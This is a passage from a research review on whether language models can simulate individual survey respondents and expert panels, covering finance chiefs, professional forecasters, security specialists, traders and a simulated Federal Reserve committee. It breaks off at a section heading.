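For every real answer, the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to answer as the same executive on the same date. The runs began in April 2026. The prompt contained up to 12 facts about the person and the company, including name, job title, industry, revenue, number of employees, share of sales abroad and credit rating. The researchers also let the model search the web but told it to ignore anything published after the information cutoff.

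The prompt also included the respondent history, which listed up to 12 of the person's answers to the same question from the previous three years, their average, and the model's earlier predictions for that person. The instructions were to treat the real answers as a strong guide to the person's usual level and style, and to depart from them only if newer information clearly supported a different answer.

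The researchers published a sample prompt, dated 15 February 2024, for the finance chief of a Midwestern company that made more than half its sales abroad. The executive had answered 55, 58 and 60 in three quarters of 2023, and the model had predicted 54.3, 56.7 and 59.0. The model had to reply with a single number.

The team ran each prompt three times and averaged the results because GPT-5.4 can give different replies to the same prompt. The replies typically differed by only two or three points, so chance variation between runs explains very little of the model's error.

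### Accuracy with and without earlier answers

Overall, the predictions had an R-squared of 0.27, meaning they accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the real answers. This is the squared correlation, so it doesn't reflect that the predictions were 3.6 points too low on average. The real answers had a standard deviation of 17.6 points, and even with the best straight-line correction, the prediction errors would have a standard deviation of about 15 points. The prediction therefore helps only modestly for a finance chief picked at random from the sample.

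Predictions were much more accurate for executives who had answered before. R-squared was 0.10 for those with no earlier answers, 0.33 for those with one to three, and 0.49 for those with more. People who answer often may be more consistent than people who answer once, so this comparison alone can't show that the history caused the improvement. To test that, the researchers repeated the predictions for a fixed set of 3,594 answers with parts of the prompt removed.

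| Information in the prompt | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Company profile | 0.095 |
| Web search | 0.095 |
| Company profile and web search | 0.096 |
| Earlier answers | 0.308 |
| Earlier answers and company profile | 0.357 |
| All three | 0.375 |

The person's own past answers improved the predictions about three times as much as all the other information combined. Without them, the model explained 10 percent of the variation in answers, but it may have done so with little ability to tell individuals apart. Average optimism rises and falls with the economy, and the published standard deviations imply that these swings account for roughly 14 percent of all the variation. A model could therefore reach 10 percent using only information about whether the economy was doing well or badly. GPT-5.4 did something close to this for first-time respondents, predicting nearly the same number for all of them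 in a given quarter.

The result does not depend on one company's model. The team repeated the exercise with Google's Gemma 4, a much smaller model that ran on a university computer without web search, and got an R-squared of 0.26.

Predictions of the group average were much better than predictions of individuals. Two standard measures, an index of consumer sentiment and professional forecasts of economic growth, together accounted for 32 percent of the movement in finance chiefs' average optimism. Adding the model's average for each quarter raised this to 72 percent.

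### What the regression controls rule out

A model could earn an R-squared of 0.27 without knowing anything about a person's current view. It might know only which executives are usually cheerful, or only when the economy looked strong, or it might repeat the last answer. Graham and colleagues tested these explanations by adding terms to a regression:

Answer = constant + b × prediction + c × previous answer + firm effect + quarter effect + error

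The coefficient b is how many points higher the real answer tends to be when the prediction is one point higher. The firm effect is a separate constant for each company. For the 97 percent of companies with only one respondent, it absorbs that person's usual level of optimism. The quarter effect is a separate constant for each quarter and absorbs anything that moved all finance chiefs' answers together. If the prediction contains no information beyond these two effects, b should fall to about zero.

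| Terms added | Explanation under test | b |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.57 |
| Firm effects | The model knows only who is usually optimistic | 0.43 |
| Quarter effects | The model knows only when finance chiefs in general were optimistic | 0.58 |
| Firm and quarter effects | The model knows both of these but nothing more | 0.28 |
| Previous answer | The model repeats last quarter's answer | 0.52 |
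| Previous answer, firm and quarter effects | The model knows all of the above but nothing more | 0.29 |

A regression with both firm and quarter effects tests whether the model can detect that a particular finance chief is gloomier than usual in a quarter when others are not. The coefficient is half its original size but clearly above zero, which is good evidence that the model tracks individuals to some degree. The regression's R-squared of 0.49 doesn't measure the model's accuracy, because it includes the contribution of several hundred company constants.

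The last row is weaker evidence because it uses only 1,818 answers, from people who had also responded in the previous quarter, and b is 2.3 times its standard error. With Gemma 4, b is 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The control for the previous answer also omits an important alternative, the average of several earlier answers. Because people's answers fluctuate, this average often predicts the next answer better than the most recent one does. A program that only averaged earlier answers could therefore pass the test in the fifth row. The researchers had already calculated this average and put it in the prompt, but none of their tables shows how well it predicts by itself. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 31 percent from history alone required a language model.

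Graham and colleagues also conclude that the prediction largely replaces the previous answer once they add fixed effects. With firm effects, c falls from 0.22 to 0.04, but part of this fall may be an artefact. Each company averages about five answers, so a high answer in one quarter raises the company's average and makes the next answer look low by comparison, which pushes c down. With quarter effects alone, c is 0.25. The conclusion is better supported for a second survey question, about the prospects of the executive's own company, where c was close to zero even without firm effects.

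### Private information and new events

On that second question, the model did nearly as well as on the economy, with an R-squared of 0.24. On expected revenue growth at the executive's own company over the next year, R-squared was only 0.07. Among people who had answered in consecutive quarters, the researchers could not distinguish the model's contribution from zero. They attribute the weaker result to the volatility of growth forecasts. Another likely reason is that a revenue forecast depends heavily on facts only the company knows. Graham and colleagues list pending orders, internal cost pressures and board-level changes of strategy among the things a model with public data can't fully recover.

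Private information accounts for only part of the model's error. Nobody knows how much of the rest comes from executives answering inconsistently, because no finance chief takes the survey twice within a few weeks.

Managers reveal some private information in what they say. In *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies*, Jha, Qian and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT read 74,429 transcripts of company conference calls from 2006 to 2020 and score whether each company planned to invest more or less. The scores correlated strongly with the investment plans that finance chiefs at the same companies reported in the Duke survey, and they helped predict actual investment for up to nine quarters. Scores like these might partly replace past answers for a finance chief who has never taken the survey, at least on questions that managers discuss in public.

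Graham and colleagues warn that the digital twins would probably get worse if the real finance chiefs stopped answering. The prompt includes only a person's answers from the previous 12 quarters and the model's own predictions for those quarters, so the person's history would be empty three years after their last survey. Accuracy could then fall toward the 10 percent it reached for newcomers. For the same reason, the researchers caution against extending the method to many companies that have never taken part.

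The study tested routine answers to a general question. The finance chiefs weren't asked how a specific event, such as a tariff doubling or a large bank failing, had changed their views. News of such events could reach the model only through its training or its web searches. The researchers suggest that digital twins could one day answer hypothetical questions, for example about a recession, but their results don't show that the answers would be right. Relying heavily on past answers may even make predictions worse after a shock, because the instructions favour the person's usual pattern when many people depart from it. A direct test would compare each person's predicted and actual *change* in the quarter after a shock, using a baseline that assumes everyone's answer moves by the average amount.

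### Whether a richer persona helps

Most executives have never answered the question a user wants to ask, so the user usually has to describe them to the AI using their biography, interviews, speeches or answers to other questions. The evidence is mixed on whether a longer description gives a better prediction, though many researchers have assumed that it does.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why a description may help so little. They split each answer into four parts:

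Answer = average answer to the question + person's general tendency + person's specific view on the question + noise

A finance chief might have a general tendency to give low ratings but hold a specific view on exports that is unusually hopeful. The researchers measured general tendencies, specific views and noise using Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which about 2,000 Americans answered some of the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. After they removed the average answer to each question, specific views made up 55 percent of the remaining variation, general tendencies 6 percent and noise 39 percent.

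A persona helps predict a person's view on a question only if it includes something related to that question. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini was given a persona built from people's answers to other questions, its predictions accounted for about a tenth of the variation in specific views. People's own earlier answers to the same questions accounted for 58 percent. This fits the results for finance chiefs, where a few old answers to the same question were more useful than a company profile and the whole web.

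Ahn and colleagues also tested whether more detail about each person improved the predictions. In a second dataset, they again removed the average answer to each question and calculated the squared correlation between GPT-4.1's predictions and the real answers. It was 0.1 percent with an empty persona, 2.2 percent with demographic facts and 4.4 percent with the person's full record from earlier surveys. More detail helped, but nearly all of the differences between people remained unexplained. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1.

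In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting that each person would give the average answer was more accurate than using the model, by 1 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. This baseline has an advantage because it uses real answers from other people, which the prompted models did not have. It is still the right comparison for anyone who already has survey data and wants to know what a digital twin would add. Ahn and colleagues found six earlier studies that compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none had reported this baseline.

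The second dataset comes from *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, which tested digital twins on a wide range of new studies. The average correlation across people was 0.20 for twins built from more than 500 earlier answers and 0.08 for an empty persona.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations. Given interviews and survey answers, Claude Opus 5.5 did 13.5 percentage points better on the General Social Survey than guessing the most common answer. The newer model may explain some of the difference from Ahn and colleagues' results, but the type of question probably matters too. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, and a two-hour life story or a set of related survey answers contains many clues to a person's views on these. Question type also mattered in Ahn and colleagues' data. The specific views that GPT-4.1-mini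 recovered accounted for 13.4 percent of the variation on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 percent on 29 other questions.

Other results suggest that the relevance of the information matters more than its amount. When participants in Park and colleagues' study wrote a short paragraph about themselves, simulations based on it were right 59.7 percent of the time, no better than those based on demographic facts. In the economic games, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys combined and 0.27 with demographic facts. *Synthetic Personalities*, which used an existing household panel, found that more personal information improved accuracy, but with diminishing gains. Accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points on questions that a model without personal information usually got wrong, and by 2.2 points on easy questions.

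Extra detail can also have side effects. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis by Florès of digital twins built from up to 500 earlier answers. The twins were easier to predict from a few profile facts than the real people. A simulated banker built this way might fit the stereotype of a cautious banker more closely than the real one does. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), more detailed written personas improved some models' estimates of the differences between political parties but worsened those of other models.

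Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a chosen set of examples, has also had mixed results. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and their answers to the target questions. Its accuracy rose from 69.0 to 75.2 percent, higher than that of Opus 5.5. In both comparisons by Ahn and colleagues, fine-tuning reduced the model's ability to recover specific views. The results probably differ because of what the training covered. In another of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, a fine-tuned model had a squared correlation of 7.6 percent on studies in its training data and 0.7 percent on new ones. Fine-tuning on other finance chiefs' answers to the same survey question might therefore help with first-time respondents, but would be unlikely to help with a question that nobody has asked before.

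### Replicas of chief executives

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said on a podcast that some of his teams had built an AI model of him, called "Dara AI", and present their slides to it before they present to him, according to Fast Company's *Meet DaraAI* (2026). It is unclear how the staff trained it, and Khosrowshahi said the engineers won't share the code with him.

Jeremy Allaire, who runs the digital-currency company Circle, used Anthropic's Claude to build a replica of himself from his podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages. More than 1,000 employees can consult it before bringing something to him, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). In April, The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026) reported that Meta was at an early stage of building an animated Mark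 Zuckerberg that could talk to employees and give them feedback.

None of these reports includes a figure for how often a replica's verdict matches the executive's. Allaire was impressed by how well his replica captured the way he thinks and writes, but an executive's impression is weak evidence that a replica would make the same decisions.

The closest thing to a measurement of how well AI can predict a named executive's answers is a test of how well it can imitate his writing style. Choudhury and three co-authors (2024) asked employees of a company to tell their chief executive's answers from those of a chatbot trained on his earlier communications. The American Association for Physician Leadership identifies the company as the software firm Zapier and the executive as Wade Foster. Employees identified the chatbot's answers correctly 59 percent of the time, somewhat better than chance.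 They also rated answers as less helpful when they believed a machine had written them, regardless of who actually had. The chatbot imitated Foster's writing fairly well, but the experiment didn't test whether it would make the same decisions as he would, such as which projects to approve.

Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying judgment in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*. They used OpenAI's tools to build personas of 181 real chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies from interviews, news articles and annual reports. Software scored each executive's texts on five moral themes, such as fairness and loyalty. In a trial with 25 of the executives, the questionnaire answers of personas given these scores correlated with the scores at 0.60 to 0.67 on four of the themes. Because the researchers had supplied the scores, this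 mainly shows that the model followed its prompt. Personas given only the executives' own words showed little consistent agreement with the scores. For all 181 executives, the team compared the personas' moral judgments with those of ordinary participants in an earlier study. The executives never answered the questions, so the accuracy of their personas is unknown.

A company could measure a replica's accuracy with fairly little work. Before each meeting, someone would show the replica the final slides and record its prediction, such as "approve", "reject" or "send back", where the executive can't see it. After a few dozen meetings on unrelated projects, the company could check how often the replica predicted the executive's decision correctly, and whether it did better than a close colleague's guesses or than always guessing the most common decision.

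Ordinary rehearsals don't produce this evidence. Teams revise their slides in response to the replica's criticism, so the executive never sees the original version. If a team drops an idea after a bad rehearsal, nobody finds out whether the executive would have liked it.

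## Simulating a panel of professional forecasters or practitioners

Many expert surveys publish answers without names, so a researcher can't look up what a particular expert said last time. The usual alternative is to simulate the whole panel. The researcher writes many personas, gives each one the data that real experts had at the time, and has the model fill in the questionnaire once per persona. The researcher can then compare the median and spread of the simulated answers with those of the real panel.

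Researchers have tried this most often with the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks about forty economists at banks, consulting firms, universities and elsewhere to forecast inflation, unemployment, output and other statistics. It publishes each answer under an ID number and separately names most of the participants, so outsiders can't tell who gave which answer. Graham and colleagues point out that a persona of a named SPF economist therefore can't include that person's earlier forecasts, which were the most useful input when simulating finance chiefs. But the ID numbers let researchers follow a forecaster from one round to the next, so a prompt could contain an anonymous forecaster's record without a biography.

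### Simulated US economists

In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024) searched public sources by name for each economist's education, employer, job title, location and country of origin, and noted whether the person gave interviews or used Twitter. They then prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to answer as that economist in a given quarter between 1999 and 2023, and gave it the economic data available at the time and the panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter. The model forecast the survey's 23 variables for the current quarter and each of the next four.

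For forecasts one quarter ahead, the simulated median had a lower average error than the human median on 16 of the 22 variables in the published results. The margins were often small, as in these examples for forecasts four quarters ahead.

| Variable | Simulated panel's average error | Human panel's average error | Quarters in which the simulated panel was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate (points) | 0.91 | 0.94 | 63% |
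| Three-month Treasury bill rate (points) | 1.15 | 1.21 | 60% |
| Consumer price inflation (points) | 2.03 | 2.06 | 55% |
| Real GDP ($ billion) | 524 | 568 | 63% |

Some of the other wins are probably artefacts. On the GDP price index, the simulated panel was closer in at least 98 percent of quarters, but both panels missed by about 22 points on an index that averaged 92. The forecasts and the outcomes probably used different base years, since economists don't misjudge the current price level by a quarter. The outcome data for core PCE inflation, a measure the Fed watches closely, can't be right either, because they average below zero and fall as low as −28 percent.

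GPT-4o mini's training text ends in October 2023, so the team also tested it on the four quarters of 2024. The human median was more accurate on 15 of the 22 variables one quarter ahead and on 17 two quarters ahead. Four quarters are too few for a firm conclusion, but the reversal is what one would expect if the model had memorized some of the earlier outcomes. For the current quarter, the reported simulated error is exactly zero on eight variables, including consumer spending and net exports. Real forecasts are not that accurate, so either the published figures got into the prompts or the table contains a mistake.

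### Removing the inputs one by one

Hansen and colleagues then removed information from the prompt in stages. The table shows the resulting error as a multiple of the error with the full prompt.

| Removed from the prompt | Real GDP, current quarter | Real GDP, four quarters ahead | Unemployment, current quarter | Unemployment, four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 1.15 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
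| Biography and economic data | 1.37 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| Biography, economic data and past median forecasts | 7.57 | 1.53 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

The biographies made little difference. Removing them changed the error by a statistically significant amount in only five of 44 comparisons (22 variables at two horizons), and chance alone would produce about two. For seven variables, the current-quarter forecasts became more accurate without them.

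Removing the past medians had by far the largest effect. Hansen and colleagues report that it increased the error for real GDP by 53 to 757 percent, although the upper figure should be 657 percent, because the error rose to 7.57 times its original size. They argue that everyone, including the model, has access to published data, but experts also have tacit knowledge and intuition that no dataset contains. In their view, the past medians give the model some of that knowledge.

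A simpler explanation, which fits the numbers better, is that the model lacks an approximate level to start from when the prompt contains no figures. The huge losses in accuracy are mostly in dollar amounts and other quantities that grow over time. For GDP, the model has to estimate how many billions of dollars it came to in a given year, at the prices of the right base year, and any past forecast would supply the approximate level. The loss is much smaller when the model can already estimate the level roughly, as with the unemployment rate, Treasury yields and consumer price inflation, where removing everything raised the error by 14 percent or less.

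The team removed the experts' past medians only after removing the economic data, which would also have supplied the level of GDP. The experiment therefore can't show how much the medians add for a model that already has the latest statistics. Testing that would require removing the medians and leaving the data in.

### Accuracy and imitation

All these errors measure distance from actual economic outcomes, not from the human forecasts. In a conference discussion also titled *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Paredes (2025) argued that if the aim is to forecast the economy well rather than to reproduce what economists expect, the survey may be the wrong benchmark, and the simulation should be compared with statistical models and the Fed's own projections. Statistical models can also use the past median.

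The two aims conflict whenever the experts are wrong. Let *a* be the simulated forecast, *h* the human forecast and *y* the outcome. Then

|a − h| ≥ |h − y| − |a − y|

The inequality means that the simulation's forecasts differ from the panel's by at least the difference between their errors. A simulation that is more accurate than the panel therefore doesn't match it. For the Treasury bill rate, this minimum distance is 0.06 points (1.21 minus 1.15), but the actual distance may be much larger. Equal accuracy doesn't show that the simulation matches the panel either. If the rate turns out to be 3 percent, forecasts of 2.8 and 3.2 percent are equally accurate but 0.4 points apart.

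The Treasury bill forecasts show the conflict clearly. When the Fed held interest rates near zero after the 2008 financial crisis, the human panel kept predicting that the three-month rate would rise within a year. The simulated panel predicted, more accurately, that it would stay near zero until the Fed began raising rates in 2015. But a central banker who used the simulation to check whether economists believed the promise of low rates would have concluded that they did, when the survey showed that many did not.

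Hansen and colleagues have described their aim and results in different ways. In January 2025, they wrote that the simulated forecasts "align closely with the accuracy and distribution of human predictions". In a draft the following month, they emphasised the simulated forecasts' greater accuracy and reported statistically significant differences in distribution for nearly every variable. In slides from November 2025, they said their goal was to mimic the participants and listed the model's lower errors among the main findings.

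A study of imitation would report how far the simulated median was from the human median each quarter, and whether it was closer than the previous quarter's human median, which was already in the prompt. It would also check whether the simulation makes the experts' usual mistakes. Paredes notes that the median human forecast reacts too little to news, while individual forecasters react too much, and that the simulated median also seems to react too much.

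The published comparison of spread is hard to use for this purpose. It appears to pool the forecasts from all 100 quarters, which mixes disagreement among economists with changes in the economy. Outliers also distort it. For housing starts, which run at about 1.3 million a year, the simulated and human medians were the same one quarter ahead, but the simulated standard deviation was higher by 57.6 million. That difference could arise if about one reply in 500 were given in thousands instead of millions.

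### More than 2,000 invented economists

In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) tested more directly whether personas help. They simulated the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of forecasters, which typically has nearly 60 respondents. Instead of researching real participants, they selected 2,368 personas from a public collection of about 370 million computer-written descriptions of people. Each persona had a neutral tone, a connection to the euro area and some expertise in monetary policy. One was a financial economist who studies how the euro area's economic cycle moves with that of the US.

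OpenAI's GPT-4o answered as each persona in 50 survey rounds from 2013 to 2025, which produced 118,400 sets of forecasts for inflation, core inflation, growth and unemployment. Each prompt also contained the latest data, the ECB's most recent policy statement and the human panel's median forecasts from the previous round. As a control, the researchers ran the same prompt without a persona 100 times per round.

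The personas did not make the forecasts more accurate. The average difference in error between the two versions was 0.01 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.31). This is compatible with the US study, where most of the losses from removing the biographies were also indistinguishable from chance, although Iadisernia and Camassa see the two results as partly at odds. A persona adds no new facts about the economy, and the model apparently applies whatever ability it has to forecast inflation whether or not the prompt calls it an expert.

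The control runs showed that varied descriptions hardly led to varied opinions in this case. They leave open whether personas help a model imitate particular people, because the 2,368 economists were invented and had no real counterparts to match.

| Forecast | Standard deviation, simulated | Standard deviation, human | Dispersion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, next year | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.17 |
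| GDP growth, next year | 0.048 | 0.257 | 0.19 |
| Unemployment, next year | 0.046 | 0.296 | 0.16 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.024 | 0.582 | 0.04 |

For most forecasts, the middle half of the personas gave exactly the same number in a typical round. This may be because the prompts showed every persona the past medians. If the last panel expected 1.8 percent inflation, repeating 1.8 is an easy and sensible answer. Iadisernia and Camassa never removed the medians, but suggest doing so in future work. Graham and colleagues' simulated finance chiefs, whose prompts contained each person's own earlier answers, had an average dispersion ratio of 0.75 within a quarter. The surveys' questions differ in kind, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that real differences in people's records produce more disagreement than differences in their job descriptions.

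The simulated and human medians were about equally accurate. Between 2013 and 2023, their average errors were identical in about half of the sixteen combinations of variable and horizon. The model did better on growth two years ahead (0.60 against 0.90 points), and the humans did better on unemployment in the current year (0.10 against 0.20). Results for the six rounds after the model's training cutoff were mixed. The model was given the human panel's medians from three months earlier, so its accuracy may come largely from them. A baseline that repeats those medians would show how much the model added.

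### Security specialists

In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) explicitly set out to imitate the staff of security operations centres, who watch an organisation's computer networks for attacks. These specialists have heavy workloads and confidential jobs, so surveys of them tend to be small. The team tested six models that are now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4, DeepSeek, Gemini Flash and two small versions of Meta's Llama. Each model answered every questionnaire ten times without web access.

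In the first setting, six real specialists answered questions about the use of AI in their centres, and the models answered as personas with matching roles, industries and organisations. The researchers knew who had given each answer, so they could compare individuals, which the economists' surveys don't allow. The models agreed little with the specialists or with one another. Their answers tended towards moderate, generic best practice, while the specialists often contradicted each other.

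This part of the study is weak evidence about specialists in general because it included only six people. A model that matches experts 70 percent of the time on a question would still match three or fewer of the six about a quarter of the time. Asking more questions reduces this noise but can't make six people representative. The agreement scores are also hard to interpret because the researchers describe their scale as running from 0 to 1 in one place and from −1 to 1 in another. They report zero similarity between models and humans in most cases, which could mean no agreement or a middling amount.

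The second setting used published percentages from an earlier survey of 20 practitioners about false alarms. Each model had to produce answers for a group of the same size. Its ten attempts were nearly identical, so the remaining errors were systematic and more runs would not remove them. How large the errors were depends on the measure. The simulated distributions looked close to the human ones on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares their overall shape, but most looked poor on the chi-square measure:

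χ² = Σᵢ (Pᵢ − Qᵢ)² / Qᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the simulated share for option i and Qᵢ is the human share. Dividing by Qᵢ makes errors on rare answers count heavily. If the simulation is ten percentage points too high, it adds 0.02 to the total for an option that half the humans chose, but 0.5 for an option that 2 percent chose. The models gave too large a share to rare options, which increased their measured error. But in a survey of 20 people, the human shares for rare options are also the least certain. If one person in 20 chose an answer, the true share among all practitioners could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a quarter.

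The third setting provides the best evidence of a real failure, because it doesn't depend on one small group. The team simulated the annual surveys of security operations centres by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, from 2017 to 2025, except 2020, which had no survey to analyse. They added GPT-3.5 Turbo because of its early training cutoff. The models' answers stayed much the same over the years, while the practitioners' answers changed. Agreement between the models and practitioners was low throughout and no better for years before a model's cutoff, so the models don't seem to have memorised the published results.

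Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that language models can help pilot a questionnaire but can't replace the experts. That is reasonable for the method they tested, in which the prompts contained no earlier answers. The simulated economists were always given the previous panel's median as a starting point. Without earlier results, a model has little basis for changing its answer from one year to the next. Adding the previous year's SANS results to the prompt would make the comparison fairer.

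### Thirty traders at a press conference

Collodel (2026), in *Interpreting the Interpreter*, used disagreement among simulated traders as the prediction. A central bank can't take back a confusing statement once markets have reacted, so it would be useful to know in advance which drafts traders will read in different ways. Collodel, of the Central Bank of Malta, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash transcripts of 293 ECB press conferences from 1998 to 2026. For each one, the model generated 30 traders with different attitudes to risk, biases and ways of reading the news, and forecast three interest rates on behalf of each trader. Collodel measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the 30 forecasts, averaged over ten runs.

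Collodel compared the simulated disagreement with the gap between the highest and lowest market rates on the day after the press conference, rather than with a survey of real traders. The rates came from overnight index swaps, contracts whose prices reflect where traders expect interest rates to go. The rank correlation was 0.53 for two-year rates, 0.46 for ten-year rates and 0.38 for three-month rates. Each correlation is based on fewer than 293 events, because the swap data begin in 2005, or in 2011 for the ten-year rate.

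Simple measures of the text did much worse. The best of them, a readability score, had a correlation of 0.23 with two-year volatility. Recent volatility is a more demanding baseline, since volatility tends to persist. By itself, volatility in the three days before the press conference explained 25 percent of the variation in volatility afterwards, and adding the simulated disagreement raised this to 38 percent. The model therefore seems to have drawn information from the transcripts that recent prices did not contain.

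Collodel reports a correlation of 0.43 across all three maturities combined, for ten press conferences held after the model's training cutoff. Long-term rates usually move more than short-term ones, and the simulated traders also disagreed more about them, so the combined correlation would be positive even if the model couldn't tell a clear press conference from a confusing one. With only ten events, separate correlations for each maturity would be very uncertain.

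The 30 traders' forecasts are also not fully independent, because the model wrote them all in a single reply and could adjust how widely they differed. The euro-area personas, which answered one at a time, barely disagreed. Collodel's measure may therefore reflect a single judgment of how ambiguous a statement is. In one check, the model had to create the traders before it saw the transcript. Their disagreement ranked 30 press conferences in an order similar to the original measure's, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.82. This makes it unlikely that the model had tailored the traders to the text, but it doesn't show that their individual traits mattered.

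As with the economists, past figures mostly improved the predicted level. When the prompt included market volatility around the previous three press conferences, the average error for ten-year rates fell by 41 percent, but the ranking of press conferences hardly changed.

Market volatility is an imperfect stand-in for disagreement among traders. On one day in March 2026, rates moved far more than the simulation implied, mainly because conflict in the Middle East escalated. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) cites work by Lahiri and Sheng showing that disagreement among forecasters misses uncertainty from future shocks that affect everyone. It also warns that prompts to the same model may not behave like independent forecasters.

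Evidence from company earnings calls is less encouraging. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) measured how much seven sets of language-model scores differed for the same call. Larger differences did not predict more disagreement among financial analysts in the next quarter, or higher trading volume and volatility around the call. The study compared models rather than personas, so it doesn't contradict Collodel's result, but it shows that disagreement between AI systems need not reflect ambiguity that people notice. A direct test of Collodel's interpretation would survey real traders after each press conference and compare the spread of their forecasts with the simulated spread.

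## Simulating a committee that argues and votes

Unlike a panel of forecasters, a committee has to reach a single decision, and its members may change their minds after hearing one another's arguments. Researchers have therefore tried to simulate the discussion as well as the members' opinions, most often for the Federal Open Market Committee.

The committee sets a target range, normally a quarter of a percentage point wide, for the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. Seven governors in Washington and five regional Reserve Bank presidents vote, with most of the presidents taking turns. The committee has normally met eight times a year. In October 2026 its chair, Kevin Warsh, announced that some meetings would discuss strategy without deciding on rates, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). At an ordinary meeting, staff economists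 present forecasts and options, and the members debate them and vote. Members who lean towards higher rates to control inflation are called hawks, and those who lean towards lower rates to support employment are called doves.

### Twelve simulated members

Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, built a committee in which OpenAI's GPT-4o plays each of the twelve voters. In the July 2026 version, a meeting has six steps:

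1. The system collects economic statistics, the committee's last statement, news and members' recent speeches. It also writes an updated version of the Beige Book, the Fed's report on regional business conditions.
2. Each member gets a persona with a biography, policy leanings and typical concerns. Warsh's describes a "doctrinal inflation hawk" who nevertheless sees a case for lower rates.
3. Each member privately recommends a rate, with reasons and a confidence level.
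4. The chair opens the discussion, and the members assess the economy without naming a rate. Junior members speak first so that senior ones influence them less.
5. The chair summarises the discussion, and each member then names a preferred rate.
6. The chair proposes a rate and may revise it if enough members object. The proposal passes unless a majority dissents, in which case the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates.

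### How beliefs change and votes count

The simulation treats each member's view of the right rate as a normal distribution with mean μ, the recommended rate, and a standard deviation σ that depends on the stated confidence c:

σ = 25 × (1 − c)/c

The result is in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A member who is 85 percent confident has a σ of 4.4 basis points, and one who is 50 percent confident has a σ of 25.

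When a member hears an argument, the system treats it as a noisy signal s with variance τ² and applies the standard rule for combining normal distributions:

New μ = (1 − w)μ + ws, where w = σ²/(σ² + τ²)

Suppose two members hear an argument for a rate 25 basis points above their own, and τ is 10. The member with 85 percent confidence moves up by about 4 basis points, and the one with 50 percent confidence by about 22.

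To measure what the discussion adds, Kazinnik and Sinclair compare it with a mechanical voting model adapted from work by Riboni and Ruge-Murcia. It starts from the same private opinions but has no discussion. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in slides for *FOMC In Silico* from March, give its rules:

Approve if |proposal − μ| ≤ tolerance × cost of dissent

Final rate = a × proposal + (1 − a) × median

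Here a is a fixed weight. In the July version, the proposal is the median, so the final rate equals the median whatever the value of a. If the proposal fails, the final rate is still the median. The mechanical model therefore outputs the median of twelve private opinions, apart from random noise, which the researchers smooth out over 10,000 runs.

### The backtest on 218 meetings

Kazinnik and Sinclair tested the system on every meeting from February 2000 to June 2026, including emergency ones. The simulated members received biographies, the statistics available at the time, and the previous meeting's actual rate and statement. The table also includes the Taylor rule, a formula that calculates a rate from inflation and the state of the economy. Predicted changes of less than 12.5 basis points count as holds.

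| Forecast | Average error, all meetings (basis points) | Direction right, all meetings | Average error, 74 meetings with a change | Direction right, 74 meetings with a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 91% | 12.8 | 92% |
| Mechanical vote, no discussion | 7.5 | 93% | 13.6 | 91% |
| No change | 12.6 | 66% | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28% | 35.0 | 66% |

The simulation clearly beat the no-change forecast at the 74 meetings where the Fed moved, but nobody knows in advance which meetings those will be. At the other 144, the no-change forecast was right, while the simulation's average error works out to about 6 basis points. It wrongly predicted a change at 14 of them. Overall, about four in five of the changes it predicted happened.

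A harder benchmark to beat is a rule that predicts the committee will repeat its last decision, because the Fed tends to raise or cut rates several times in a row. Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, found that this rule was right at 25 of 32 meetings (78 percent) from 2022 to 2025. It would have been right at three of the first four meetings of 2026, bringing the total to 28 of 36. Kazinnik and Sinclair's results by period imply that their simulation was right at 29 of the same 36. Over this period, the simulation, with twelve personas and two rounds of discussion, predicted the direction of the Fed's decisions about as well as a rule that needs no model.

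The discussion did not improve accuracy. The mechanical vote had a slightly lower average error overall, but a slightly higher one when rates changed. In a separate check, removing the discussion reduced the average error from 8.3 to 8.0 basis points. The system's accuracy therefore comes from the private opinions. Removing the chair's opening or the economic round raised dissent by roughly 40 percent but did not detectably change accuracy. Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that deliberation builds consensus rather than adding information.

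This may not hold for the real committee. Holm-Hadulla (2026), in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, points out that all the simulated members receive the same information and differ only in their personas. They have no private facts to share, so a discussion can add little. Real members read different sources, which may lead them to different beliefs about the economy.

### How demanding the test was

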